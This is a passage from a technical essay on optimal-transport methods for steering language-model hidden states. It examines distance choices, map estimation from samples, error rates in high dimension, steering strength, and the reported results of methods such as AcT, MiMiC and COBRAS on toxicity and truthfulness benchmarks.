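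A developer may reply that they have one trained model, with one definite set of numbers. Yao and colleagues accept that distances are facts about those numbers, but say that anyone drawing a broader conclusion has to show that the distances are stable across training runs. Even for a single model, a definite distance may not track content.

In most current language models, each layer's components read the residual stream through a normalisation layer, which removes nearly all information about the vector's length. An edit with a larger squared displacement can therefore change a component's input less. Moving the state $(10, 0)$ to $(20, 0)$ has a squared displacement of 100, but the next component reads almost the same input, though its output is then smaller relative to the longer state. Moving $(10, 0)$ to $(8, 6)$ has a squared displacement of only 40, but it turns the state by 37 degrees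 and so changes the input much more.

The Euclidean map depends most on the coordinates that vary most, so a single extreme coordinate can dominate it. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and 4,095 others have a standard deviation of 0.5, that coordinate contributes about 91% of the total variance. The optimal map then mostly keeps the states in order along that coordinate.

Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, recorded them for 200 prompts at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Only 57 to 63 of the 4,096 directions had a variance above 0.01. The count would probably rise with more text, because a sample of 200 prompts can show variation in at most 199 directions. But most of those 199 also had very little variance.

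### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch proposed the causal inner product as a way to choose a geometry. Yao and colleagues say it makes concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the gender of the person it describes. It also relates a classifier's weights to a displacement, and the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) says it unifies the geometry of probing and steering.

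The evidence for this inner product is disputed. According to Yao and colleagues, Golechha and colleagues argue that directions in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly orthogonal anyway, and that whitening, which rescales vectors so that they spread equally in all directions, can itself produce orthogonality. If so, the orthogonality of unrelated concepts is weak evidence that the inner product reflects how the model organises them.

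If $A$ whitens the token vectors, then in the corresponding distance between final hidden states, $M$ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, and $v^\top M v$ is the variance, across the vocabulary, of how much the move $v$ changes each token's score. A move that raises every score equally has length zero, as it should. But this distance gives a rare token the same weight as one the model is about to output.

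### Distances taken from the output

Weighting the tokens by the model's own probabilities gives a distance based on the output distribution. For a short move $v$ from the final hidden state $h$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_h\,\|\,p_{h+v}) \approx \tfrac12\, v^\top G(h)\, v,$$

where $p_h$ is the distribution of the next token and $G(h)$ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors when tokens are drawn from $p_h$. At an earlier layer, the matrix becomes $J^\top G J$, where the Jacobian $J$ describes how a small change there affects the final state. *LEACE* similarly suggests reading $\|v\|_M^2$ as a local approximation to a divergence such as KL.

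Suppose there are only two tokens, and the first token's score exceeds the second's by $10h_1 + 0.1h_2$. At $h = (0,0)$, each token has a probability of 50%. Moving 0.1 along the first coordinate raises the first token's probability to 73%, while moving 1 along the second raises it only to 52.5%. The second move is ten times as long, but the change it makes to the token probabilities, measured by KL divergence, is about a hundredth as large.

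This distance is closer to what a developer cares about, but it is harder to use for transport. The matrix $G(h)$ changes from state to state, so no single $M$ works for the whole cloud and the method of stretching the coordinates fails. The approximation holds only for short moves, while steering often requires long ones. Moving in a direction that doesn't affect the next token adds nothing to the distance, so many maps can tie for the least transport cost, even though such a move may affect a later token. Entesari and colleagues avoid some of these problems by penalising KL divergence directly, without requiring the edited states to match a target distribution.

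### Different vectors with similar scores

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that very different steering vectors can have the same effect. If the Jacobian from a hidden state to the token scores sends a vector to zero, adding that vector to the steering vector doesn't change the scores to first order, however much it changes the displacement. But the Jacobian differs between prompts, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated the number of directions the Jacobian sends to zero from the spread of the hidden states, not from the Jacobian.

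Their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each of five traits, such as formality and politeness, they computed a steering vector as the difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts. They added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to the steering vector and had automatic classifiers rate the model's text. With ten random vectors per trait, the ratings differed on average by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the conventional limit of 0.2 for a negligible effect. This is weak evidence if the steering vector is much longer than 1, because the random vector would then be tiny by comparison.

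They also compared the difference of means with the direction in which the hidden states varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were about 123 degrees apart, but the ratings differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The difference would also be small if both vectors barely affected the ratings, so the size of each vector's own effect matters. In a further test on different kinds of prompt, adding a perpendicular vector substantially changed the ratings for truthfulness and agreeableness, by about 0.7 standard deviations.

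A test on the token scores makes the vectors look less interchangeable. This time, the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector. Adding it moved Qwen's scores 85 to 105% as far as steering had, depending on the trait, and Llama's 54 to 84% as far. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length moved the scores further. In Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector moved them 0.67 to 0.73 times as far as the replacement did. But the replacement also moves the hidden state about $\sqrt2$ times as far, so we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 from the lengths alone. Llama's ratios are lower, from 0.47 to 0.68.

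These experiments show that a trait rating can stay nearly the same while the token scores change a lot. They therefore don't establish that the vectors have the same effect on the output, and a good rating for the target concept doesn't show how much else an edit changed.

### Spheres, kernels and learned flows

Several recent steering methods replace Euclidean geometry, and some outperform older methods. Those gains support a different version of premise 3 only if they come from the new distance rather than from other changes in the same method.

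The closest test is COBRAS, which Dalili and colleagues present in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*. COBRAS treats hidden states as points on a sphere and uses the squared length of the shortest path along the surface as its ground cost. It computes a regularised coupling between source and target samples, uses the resulting weights to move each state towards target samples and away from source samples, and then restores the state's original length. The sphere is a reasonable approximation because the lengths of hidden states vary little within a layer. In the four main models, their standard deviation was at most 8.5% of the mean from the fourth layer on.

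COBRAS also changes how strongly it steers. An alignment coefficient weakens the edit for states that already point in the desired direction, and a gate weakens or disables it for prompts unlike the data used for fitting. Dalili and colleagues fitted the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested side effects on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then changed one part at a time in Llama-3.1-8B:

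| Version | Truthful and informative answers | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0% | 48.7% |
| Full method | 63.6% | 49.5% |
| Euclidean instead of spherical distance | 61.5% | 15.1% |
| Equal weights instead of the coupling's | 62.9% | 49.7% |
| No alignment coefficient, same average step | 50.4% | 49.4% |
| No gate | 67.6% | 0.6% |

Switching to Euclidean distance lowered the score on the target task by only about two percentage points, roughly twice the standard deviation between runs. The large loss on GSM8K came from the gate, which also uses the distance and allowed much more steering on mathematics problems when that distance was Euclidean. Spherical distance thus helped the gate recognise unfamiliar prompts, but the experiment gives little evidence that it measures an edit's size better.

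The small effect on the target task makes sense geometrically. For two states of equal length, Euclidean distance and distance along the sphere both depend only on the angle between them. The distance along the sphere is about 1% longer at 30 degrees and 11% longer at 90 degrees. Working on a sphere also doesn't guarantee good results. In the same study, SphericalSteer, an earlier method that rotates hidden states without changing their length, scored 61.4% on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 64.8% for the unsteered model and 69.7% for COBRAS.

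*Kernelized Activation Steering* measures similarity with a Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, so samples much further away than $\sigma$ hardly affect an edit. The distance inside the kernel is still Euclidean, and so is the optional penalty on movement, which most of the experiments didn't use. The kernel gives each state its own direction based on nearby samples, so the method's better results on some tasks support local adaptation, not a new measure of small edits. *Steering by Influence* uses the curvature of the model's training loss only to give more weight to examples that express the concept strongly, and it leaves the ground cost unchanged.

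Steering can also work well without minimising any measure of displacement. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) train a network called FLAS to move hidden states in several small steps. The training rewards the model for predicting text that expresses the concept and includes no penalty on distance. They test it on AxBench, which combines ratings for concept expression, instruction following and fluency into a score from 0 to 2. With Gemma-2-2B-IT, FLAS scored 1.015 on concepts absent from its training, while prompting the model to express the concept scored 0.762. On concepts for which the methods had training examples, the difference of means scored 0.178 and the transport maps of Rodríguez and colleagues scored at most 0.187. FLAS had 97.6 million trainable parameters and about 16,000 training concepts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out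 a distance penalty.

### The case for squared Euclidean distance

Squared Euclidean distance gives closed formulas such as MiMiC's, but so does the distance defined by any fixed $M$, after stretching the coordinates. Convenience is therefore a reason to prefer squared Euclidean distance only over distances that vary from state to state, such as those based on the model's output.

Simple methods also remain strong baselines in some settings. For example, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (November 2026) still uses LEACE as its main method for erasing a concept from all data at once. But the success of LEACE or plain steering isn't evidence for Euclidean distance over another inner product, because each method makes the same edit whichever inner product is used. Evidence for premise 3 has to come from methods whose edits depend on the distance, such as MiMiC or full transport.

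The best argument for Euclidean distance is that its critics don't agree on a replacement. Nguyen and colleagues give more weight to steps in directions where hidden states are usually large. The Mahalanobis distance, which is standard in statistics and sets $M = \Sigma^{-1}$, does nearly the opposite. Take a centred cloud with variances of 4 and 1 along two axes, and two steps of equal Euclidean length, one along each axis. The squared length of the first step is four times that of the second under Nguyen and colleagues' proposal, and a quarter of it under Mahalanobis. This disagreement makes Euclidean distance a sensible default, but it doesn't show that a Euclidean optimal map disturbs the model least.

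A developer can check how much the choice of distance matters in a particular case by fitting the map with several values of $M$ and comparing where each hidden state goes. If the destinations are nearly the same, premise 3 has little practical effect. If they differ by as much as the edit moves the states, "minimal" describes the chosen distance more than the edit, and the developer should compare the resulting texts before choosing a map.

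## From a fitted sample to new hidden states

Premise 4 is that a map fitted on samples also gives the smallest edit for new states. But an optimal matching gives destinations only for the sampled states, and a steered model will rarely compute one of those exact states again. Steering therefore needs an out-of-sample extension, a rule that turns the matching into an edit for every state. Several such rules exist, and their edits differ most where the fitting data are sparse.

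### Where the optimal map is undefined

Brenier's theorem determines the optimal map only where the source distribution has mass. Suppose the toxic texts are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on some coordinate and the non-toxic texts from 3 to 4. The optimal map adds 3 to every toxic value. If a new text has the value 2, a map may send it to 4, 5 or 100 and still be optimal, because no source mass lies at 2. Requiring the map to preserve order would only rule out destinations below 4.

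For the least edit that matches the means, Singh and colleagues show that the matrix is not unique if the source states have no variance in some directions. What the matrix does in those directions doesn't change how far the source states move. A sample of 32 sentences spans at most 31 directions around its mean, so with 4,096 coordinates, it leaves the matrix undetermined in at least 4,065 directions. Plain steering uses the identity matrix, which preserves differences between states. This is a sensible convention, but other matrices would move the sampled states equally far.

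### Ways to extend a matching

In *Statistical Inference for Optimal Transport Maps*, Balakrishnan, Manole and Wasserman (2025) describe a simple way to extend an optimal matching between two samples to new states. The method finds the source sample nearest to the new state and returns the target sample matched to it. If the coupling splits a source sample's weight among several target samples, barycentric projection first averages them into a single destination. A variant instead adds the nearest sample's displacement to the new state, which preserves the new state's difference from that sample.

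Suppose the source samples are at 0 and 4 and their partners are at 1 and 9. The table compares these two rules with a straight line through the pairs and with the entropic map explained below.

| State | Nearest sample's partner | Nearest sample's displacement | Straight line | Entropic map, $\varepsilon = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a sample) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.95 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
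| 2.1 | 9 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 9 | 15 | 21 | 9.0 |

Both nearest-neighbour rules jump between 1.9 and 2.1. At 10, beyond all the samples, the destinations range from 9 to 21.

In more than one dimension, the nearest-neighbour rule can also fail to be optimal. Suppose the optimal matching pairs the samples $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ with $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ respectively. The rule sends a new state at $(0.4, 5)$ to $(0,0)$ and one at $(0.6, 0)$ to $(1,1)$, for a total squared displacement of 26.3. Swapping the two destinations would produce the same output distribution with a total of only 16.7. The rule's map approaches the optimal map as the number of samples grows, provided that the optimal map is Lipschitz, meaning that it never separates two states by more than a constant times their original distance.

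Another approach fits a function to the matched pairs. Perrot, Courty and colleagues (2016), in *Mapping Estimation for Discrete Optimal Transport*, compute the coupling and the function together, so each can adjust to the other. The function is either linear or a combination of kernels, which are bump-shaped functions centred on the samples. For linear functions, a penalty on the distance between the matrix and the identity discourages large changes. The method assumes that the true map is nearly linear or smooth enough for the kernel. A linear map must also have a symmetric matrix to achieve the least movement, and a least-squares fit may not produce one. *Statistical Optimal Transport posed as Learning Kernel Embedding* (2020) also uses kernels, and its estimate applies to new states because the kernel smooths between samples.

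*Deep Barycentric Regression for Optimal Transport Map Estimation and Its Statistical Optimality* (2026) instead trains a neural network to predict each source sample's average partner under the unregularised coupling. This turns map estimation into ordinary regression. The resulting map can be smoother than a nearest-neighbour rule, but a standard network need not be the gradient of a convex function.

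The entropic map, which Pooladian and Niles-Weed proposed in *Entropic estimation of optimal transport maps* (2021), comes directly from the regularised problem. Solving that problem gives a number $g_i$ for each target sample $y_i$, and the map is a weighted average of the target samples:

$$\hat T_\varepsilon(x) = \frac{\sum_i y_i\, e^{(g_i-\|x-y_i\|^2)/\varepsilon}}{\sum_i e^{(g_i-\|x-y_i\|^2)/\varepsilon}}.$$

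The formula applies to any state $x$, including states outside the sample. Like the barycentric projection it extends, it produces its output distribution with the least possible movement, but that distribution is generally not the target.

An average of target samples lies within their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them. Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015) note this for barycentric projection in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*. With 32 target samples, the hull has at most 31 dimensions, so the entropic map erases any differences between states that don't affect their position along those dimensions, which may include differences in topic. Adding a displacement to the new state avoids this loss, which is a good reason to steer with displacements rather than destinations.

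Neural networks can also represent the convex function itself. The method of Makkuva, Taghvaei and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Transport Mapping via Input Convex Neural Networks*, relies on the fact that the right convex function $\varphi$ minimises

$$\int \varphi\, d\mu + \int \varphi^*\, d\nu, \qquad \varphi^*(y) = \max_x\,[\langle x,y\rangle - \varphi(x)].$$

One network represents a convex function because it uses only non-negative weights between layers and suitable activation functions. A second network approximates the maximisation inside $\varphi^*$. The gradient of the trained convex function gives an edit for any hidden state. This edit always moves states as little as possible to reach the distribution it produces, but that distribution is close to the target only if training succeeds.

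Korotin, Li and colleagues (2021) tested such solvers in *Do Neural Optimal Transport Solvers Work?* They compared each solver's map with the correct one on pairs of distributions, including distributions of images, whose optimal maps were known. Many solvers that did well in applications did not recover the optimal map faithfully, and a more accurate map didn't necessarily improve an application's results. A steering method's success is therefore weak evidence that its network has found the map that moves representations the least.

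### What high dimension does to the error

Statisticians measure a fitted map's error as its average squared distance from the optimal map $T_0$ over new source states. Good guarantees need a regularity condition. For some positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the optimal map must stretch distances in every direction by a factor of at least $\alpha$ and at most $\beta$. Under this condition, Balakrishnan and colleagues show that the map is stable: good estimates of the two distributions give a good estimate of the map. If the distributions also have slightly more than four finite moments, the error of the nearest-neighbour map satisfies

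$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat T - T_0\|^2 \;\lesssim\; n^{-2/d}\log n$$

for $n$ samples per class in $d \ge 5$ dimensions. Up to the logarithm, Hütter and Rigollet proved that no method can guarantee a better rate for all maps that meet the condition.

With 4,096 coordinates, halving this bound on the error takes about $2^{2048}$ times as many samples, a number with 617 digits. The rate describes the hardest distributions in the class, so a particular pair of clouds may need far fewer samples. But for a fit on a few hundred sentences, a guarantee that covers all regular maps puts almost no limit on the error.

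Smoother distributions allow a faster rate. If both densities have $s$ derivatives and are bounded away from zero on a known region, methods that Manole and colleagues analysed achieve

$$n^{-2(s+1)/(2s+d)}$$

for $d \ge 3$, which matches the lower bound by Hütter and Rigollet. To bring the error down in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ in 4,096 dimensions, the densities would need about 2,046 derivatives.

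The regularity condition can fail in ordinary cases, such as the earlier example where the optimal map splits one small cloud of comments between two opposite stances. The optimal map can still be estimated if the source distribution is known and regular, because the map is the gradient of a convex function. The guaranteed rate is only $n^{-1/(3d)}$, and whether it can be improved is an open question.

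Balakrishnan (2026) proves in *The Fundamental Limits of Valid Transport Map Estimation* that, under the stability condition, learning any transport map is no easier than learning the one with the least movement. This is because any accurate transport map also yields an accurate estimate of the target distribution, and estimating that distribution is already the hard part. When stability fails, some other transport maps are much easier to learn than the optimal one, so insisting on the least movement, as premise 2 does, makes the edit harder to estimate.

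A researcher can test the fitted map on held-out data by applying it to new toxic states and comparing the results with new non-toxic states. In the same analysis, Balakrishnan proves that the squared Wasserstein distance between the edited and non-toxic distributions is at most the average squared distance from the fitted map to the nearest valid transport map, with equality if the edited distribution has a density. So the comparison can show whether the map still produces the non-toxic distribution, but not whether it moves the states as little as possible.

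### Low dimension, smoothness and shrinkage

One reply is that hidden states occupy fewer than 4,096 dimensions. If both clouds lie near surfaces of dimension $k$, the distance between sample and population depends on $k$ rather than on the number of coordinates, and the stability bound carries this improvement over to the map. Halving the error takes about 32 times as many samples when $k = 10$ and about a billion times as many when $k = 60$. Venkatesh and Kurapath found roughly 60 directions with appreciable variance in Llama's hidden states. The states could lie near a curved surface of much lower dimension within those directions, but the number of directions alone doesn't show that a general map is learnable.

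*Geometry-Aware Optimal Transport* (2026) makes use of low dimension by estimating the data's intrinsic dimension and using it to correct estimates of Wasserstein distance, which become considerably more accurate. But an edit needs a destination for every state, which a single distance does not provide.

Smoothness can help even in infinite dimensions. According to *Sieve Estimation of Optimal Transport Maps from Paired Data in Gaussian Spaces* (2026), Ponnoprat and Imaizumi established minimax rates in 2025 for infinite-dimensional distributions under smoothness conditions on each coordinate. This result helps with steering only if the map between the two classes meets such conditions, which a few hundred sentences can hardly establish.

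Entropic regularisation is another way to make estimation easier in high dimension. For a fixed $\varepsilon$ and bounded distributions, Balakrishnan and colleagues report that the squared error in estimating the entropic map falls like $1/n$ in any dimension, although the constant can be very large. But the entropic map does not carry the source distribution exactly onto the target. Shrinking $\varepsilon$ toward zero removes this bias but makes estimation in high dimension hard again.

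Most steering methods avoid the problem by restricting the map. Plain steering estimates only the difference of means, whose expected squared error is

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_S}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_T}{m}$$

for $n$ source and $m$ target samples. If each of 4,096 coordinates has a variance of 1, this is 256 with 32 sentences per class and about 4 with 2,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on the squared length of the true difference, but the error falls in proportion to the sample size. Rodríguez and colleagues also estimate a scale for each coordinate, which makes 8,192 numbers in all.

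MiMiC, which matches means and covariances, needs far more data. A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million free entries. MiMiC's formula requires the inverse of the estimated matrix, which doesn't exist with fewer than 4,097 samples. Singh and colleagues reduced the hidden states of Llama 2 to 768 dimensions before their experiment with biographies. Even with 8,192 independent Gaussian samples, twice the number of coordinates, the estimated variances along the principal directions range from about 0.09 to 2.9 when every true variance is 1. Two classes with identical covariances would then seem to differ, and MiMiC would stretch and squeeze their states when a shift would be enough.

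Shrinkage reduces this noise by mixing each estimated covariance $S$ with a round one:

$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\lambda)\,S + \lambda\tau I,$$

where $\tau$ is the average estimated variance and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The matrix in MiMiC's formula remains symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so the edit is still the least movement to the distribution it produces, but it no longer matches the estimated covariance exactly. With $\lambda = 1$ for both classes, MiMiC only shifts the cloud and rescales it evenly around its mean. If the two average variances are equal, it becomes plain steering. Limited data therefore push a cautious researcher back towards the difference of means.

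### Fitted on one kind of state, used on another

The statistical guarantees assume that new states come from the same distribution as the fitting sample, but in language models the new states often don't. Singh and colleagues fit on last tokens but edit at every step of generation, and they suggest that this mismatch may be why their toxicity results fell short of the best methods. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* also fits its transport on last-token states, then edits each token the model generates.

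Fitting a map on averages over whole texts can give it the wrong scale for single tokens. Suppose that, along one coordinate, each toxic text has an underlying level that varies across texts with a variance of 1, and its tokens vary around that level with a variance of 24. For non-toxic texts, the two variances are 7 and 24. If each text has 24 tokens that vary independently around its level, text averages have a variance of $1 + 24/24 = 2$ in the toxic class and $7 + 24/24 = 8$ in the non-toxic class. The optimal linear map between averages therefore doubles every deviation from the mean. Single tokens have a variance of 25 in the toxic class and 31 in the non-toxic class, so applying this map to toxic tokens gives them a variance of 100 instead of 31. Plain steering doesn't have this problem when all texts are equally long, because the difference between the class means is then the same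 for text averages and tokens.

Some positions in a text have hidden states unlike any in the fitting data. In IBM's Granite-3.1-2B, Makarov found that the hidden state at the first position had a median length of 4,146 at the steered layer, compared with 14.4 for other tokens. Makarov left this position out of the fitting data but still applied the edit to it. Adding a vector of ordinary length barely changes such a state, but a linear map that stretches it by 10% moves it by about 415, or 29 times the median length for other tokens.

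A map can also add the correct average vector on the sample it was fitted to and a different one on text from another source. Makarov fitted a map with 32 clusters on tokens from online comments and compared the average vector it added with the difference of means. On the fitting tokens, the two differed by 5 to 13% of the length of the difference of means. On tokens from the test prompts, they differed by 17 to 22%, because those tokens fell into the clusters in different proportions.

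### Deciding which states to edit

A transport map from toxic to non-toxic states has no defined purpose for a state that is already non-toxic. The program therefore needs a rule for deciding which states are toxic, and transport theory doesn't provide one. The labels in the fitting data apply to complete texts, but the program must classify a state in the middle of a sentence.

For generation, Singh and colleagues found that editing only states closer to the toxic mean worked better than using a trained classifier. They also tried editing every state. The table uses the same toxicity score as their main experiment. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, measures how badly the edited model predicts ordinary text.

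| Edit of GPT-2 Large | States edited | Toxicity score | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.39 | 22.6 |
| Equal means | Closer to toxic mean | 0.33 | 22.7 |
| Equal means | All | 0.28 | 23.7 |
| Equal means and covariances | Closer to toxic mean | 0.29 | 24.2 |
| Equal means and covariances | All | 0.17 | 54.0 |

Editing every state reduced toxicity the most, but with the covariance-matching edit it also more than doubled perplexity. The mean shift did little damage to ordinary text. A simple example shows why the two edits can differ so much. Suppose toxic states have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and non-toxic states have mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The optimal map sends $x$ to $3 + 2x$. Applied to non-toxic states, it moves their mean to 9 and doubles their standard deviation to 4. The mean shift adds 3 to every state, so it moves their mean only to 6 and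 leaves their spread unchanged. A map that fits the source class more closely can therefore do more harm to states outside it.

A gate that weakens the edit for unfamiliar prompts, like the one in COBRAS, reduces this risk. It also changes the claim, because a developer who disables the edit for prompts unlike the fitting data no longer relies on premise 4 for those prompts.

### Edits that change later states

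An edit at one layer also changes the states that later edits act on. Suppose the toxic mean is 0 and the non-toxic mean is 4 at two successive layers, and the second layer simply copies the first. If a researcher fits both shifts on the unedited model, each shift adds 4, and the toxic mean ends up at 8. Fitting the layers in order avoids this mistake, because the second fit uses states that already include the first edit, so the second shift is 0. Makarov reports that Abdullaev and colleagues fit their maps in this order when they steer every layer.

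Fitting in order doesn't account for changes in the text. The fitting data are comments that people wrote, while a steered model continues from text it generated while steered. In Makarov's experiments, about three quarters of the edited positions held generated tokens. When only one layer is edited, an edit at one position can change the states entering that layer at later positions only by changing which words the model writes.

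To see how much generated text mattered, Makarov applied the maps to continuations from the unsteered model. For the map with 32 clusters, the gap between the average vector and the difference of means hardly changed. For a similar map with four clusters, the gap rose from 1% to 11% in Gemma and fell from 20% to 14% in Granite. Text from the steered models could differ further. A researcher could generate text with the edit on, record the new states, and refit the map on them, but the refitted map would change the text again.

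### Steering strength

Most methods let the user multiply the displacement by a strength $t$:

$$T_t(x) = x + t\,\big(T(x)-x\big).$$

For a strength $t$ between 0 and 1, the map $T_t$ moves each state a fraction $t$ of the way along the straight line to its destination. If $T$ is the optimal map, $T_t$ also reaches the distribution it produces with the least average squared displacement, which is $t^2$ times that of the full map. The intermediate distributions then form the shortest path between source and target in Wasserstein distance. Courty and colleagues are mainly interested in $t = 1$, because only the full map moves the source samples onto the target distribution.

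A partial edit is therefore the smallest edit that reaches a halfway distribution, but that distribution may not resemble natural states. If toxic states lie near 0 and non-toxic ones near 4, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, a half-strength edit moves the toxic states to around 2, four standard deviations from either mean. The argument that later layers work best with familiar states doesn't support stopping halfway.

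Above 1, the edit passes the target, and it may stop being a least movement of any kind. Suppose the toxic states have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the non-toxic ones have mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. The optimal map is $T(x) = 3 + 0.5x$, and other strengths give these edits:

| Strength | Edit | Mean | Standard deviation | Order of the states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.5 + 0.75x$ | 1.5 | 0.75 | Kept |
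| 1 | $3 + 0.5x$ | 3 | 0.5 | Kept |
| 2 | $6$ | 6 | 0 | Lost |
| 3 | $9 - 0.5x$ | 9 | 0.5 | Reversed |

At strength 2, the edit moves every state to the same point, which erases all information on this coordinate. At strength 3, the states are spread out again but in reverse order. A linear optimal map remains a least movement at a strength $t > 1$ only if every eigenvalue of its matrix is at least $(t-1)/t$, which is 2/3 at strength 3. Plain steering always meets this condition because all its eigenvalues are 1, but above strength 1 it overshoots the target mean.

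Blurred couplings are especially vulnerable to high edit strengths. With extreme regularisation, barycentric projection sends every state to the target mean $m_T$, so strength 3 sends $x$ to $3m_T - 2x$, which reverses the cloud of states and doubles its spread. This may help explain why a strongly regularised map destroyed the text at strength 3 in Makarov's experiments.

Researchers use strengths above 1 because they are effective. Makarov ran the transport maps at strengths of up to 3 and plain steering at up to 6, although strength 3 raised perplexity by 23 to 37% even on prompts that weren't toxic. The need for such strengths also casts doubt on premise 1. If target-like states produce target-like text, a strength of 1 should be enough, since it moves a toxic state all the way to a non-toxic destination. A developer who wants a stronger effect could fit the map to a more extreme target,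 such as unusually polite comments, and use it at strength 1, so that the edit aims at states that real texts produce.

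## What transport-based steering has done in language models

Most transport methods for language models extend plain steering by rescaling each coordinate as well as shifting it, training the edits at all layers together, or moving different regions of hidden states along different vectors. If such a method leaves less toxicity than steering with the difference of means, the improvement may come from stronger edits, more parameters or better training examples rather than from transport. A convincing test would change only the part that comes from transport. It would also compare side effects at equal toxicity, because almost any steering method removes more toxicity and does more damage at a higher strength.

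### A separate line for each coordinate

Rodríguez and colleagues call their method Activation Transport, or AcT. Its main version, Linear-AcT, is the straight-line fit to sorted pairs described earlier. It replaces the value $a$ of each coordinate with $\omega a + \beta$. With $a_{(i)}$ and $b_{(i)}$ for the $i$-th smallest source and target values, the line has

$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i (a_{(i)}-m_a)(b_{(i)}-m_b)}{\sum_i (a_{(i)}-m_a)^2} = r\,\frac{\sigma_b}{\sigma_a}, \qquad \beta = m_b-\omega m_a.$$

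Here $m_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of the source values, $m_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are those of the target values, and $r$ is the correlation between the two sorted lists. The edited values have the target's mean and a standard deviation of $r\sigma_b$. If the two lists have the same shape, $r$ is 1 and the line reproduces the target values exactly. Otherwise, the edited values are less spread out than the target values. In the earlier example with toxic values 1, 2 and 6 and non-toxic values −4, 0 and 1, $r$ is about 0.79, so the edited values have about 79% of the target's standard deviation.

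Such lines can't change the correlations between coordinates, so the edited states can match the non-toxic ones exactly on every coordinate and still have a different joint distribution. Suppose half of the toxic states are at $(1,1)$ and half at $(-1,-1)$, while half of the non-toxic states are at $(1,-1)$ and half at $(-1,1)$. Each coordinate takes the values 1 and −1 equally often in both classes, so both lines leave every value unchanged, and no edited state matches a non-toxic one. Matching each coordinate is enough if the coordinates are independent within each class, but there is no reason to expect that of hidden states.

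Rodríguez and colleagues fit the layers in order and report that this steers more effectively than fitting every layer on the unedited model. They also test a simpler version, Mean-AcT, which fixes $\omega$ at 1 and so adds only the difference of means at each edited layer. The two versions differ only in rescaling, so comparing them shows what rescaling contributes.

In the toxicity test, two models continued 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead to toxic text. The table gives the share of continuations that a classifier labelled toxic, each model's perplexity on Wikipedia, and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. ITI-C is an earlier method that adds a vector derived from a linear classifier.

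| Method | Gemma-2-2B: toxic | Perplexity | MMLU | Llama-3-8B: toxic | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1% | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| ITI-C | 0.74% | 14.90 | 52.6% | 1.60% | 9.48 | 64.7% |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 14.21 | 51.6% | 1.38% | 9.56 | 64.7% |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 14.79 | 51.3% | 1.35% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

The toxicity scores of Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT differ by much less than either method's scores varied between runs, so on this task the shifts account for the whole measurable effect. For each method, the researchers chose the strength with the lowest toxicity among those that raised Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1. Other side effects can still differ between methods. In Gemma, for example, both versions of AcT reduced MMLU accuracy more than ITI-C did.

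The truthfulness comparison comes closer to holding damage equal, because Rodríguez and colleagues chose each rival method's strength so that its MMLU accuracy stayed near AcT's. They measured the share of TruthfulQA questions for which the model gave the correct option the highest probability. In Gemma, this share rose from 21.1% to 24.5% with ITI-C, 25.1% with Mean-AcT and 26.0% with Linear-AcT. In Llama, it rose from 25.5% to 30.1%, 32.9% and 33.2%, respectively. Linear-AcT's rescaling thus seems to help slightly in Gemma, where the difference exceeds the variation between runs, but the shift alone provides about four fifths of the gain there and nearly all of it in Llama.

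A third experiment steered Gemma to write about given concepts, such as football or clouds. Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, where the median share of sentences containing the concept was 87%. Strength 1 is the full transport map, so this result fits premise 1, that edited states should resemble target states. Mean-AcT worked best at about 2.5. ITI-C, at a strength of about 5, produced the concept about as often as Linear-AcT, at a similar perplexity. Linear-AcT's practical benefit may therefore only be that users don't have to search for a good strength.

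AcT also works on image generators. In Stable Diffusion XL, Linear-AcT at strength 1 raised the share of images with a requested style, as judged by a classifier, from about 12% to 95%. The images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt. AcT was also used to remove pink elephants from images whose prompts said there should be none, a request that image generators often get wrong. It preserved the rest of the image better than ITI-C. The style prompts come in pairs, but AcT does not use the pairing because it sorts the values of each coordinate separately.

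Rescaling has no clear advantage over plain shifts in other comparisons either. Makarov cites two studies from 2026, led by Dung Nguyen and by Julian Skifstad, in which Mean-AcT was at least as effective as Linear-AcT on Gemma-2-2B. As described earlier, AcT barely beat the difference of means on AxBench, and Singh and colleagues' covariance matching reduced toxicity further but made the output less natural.

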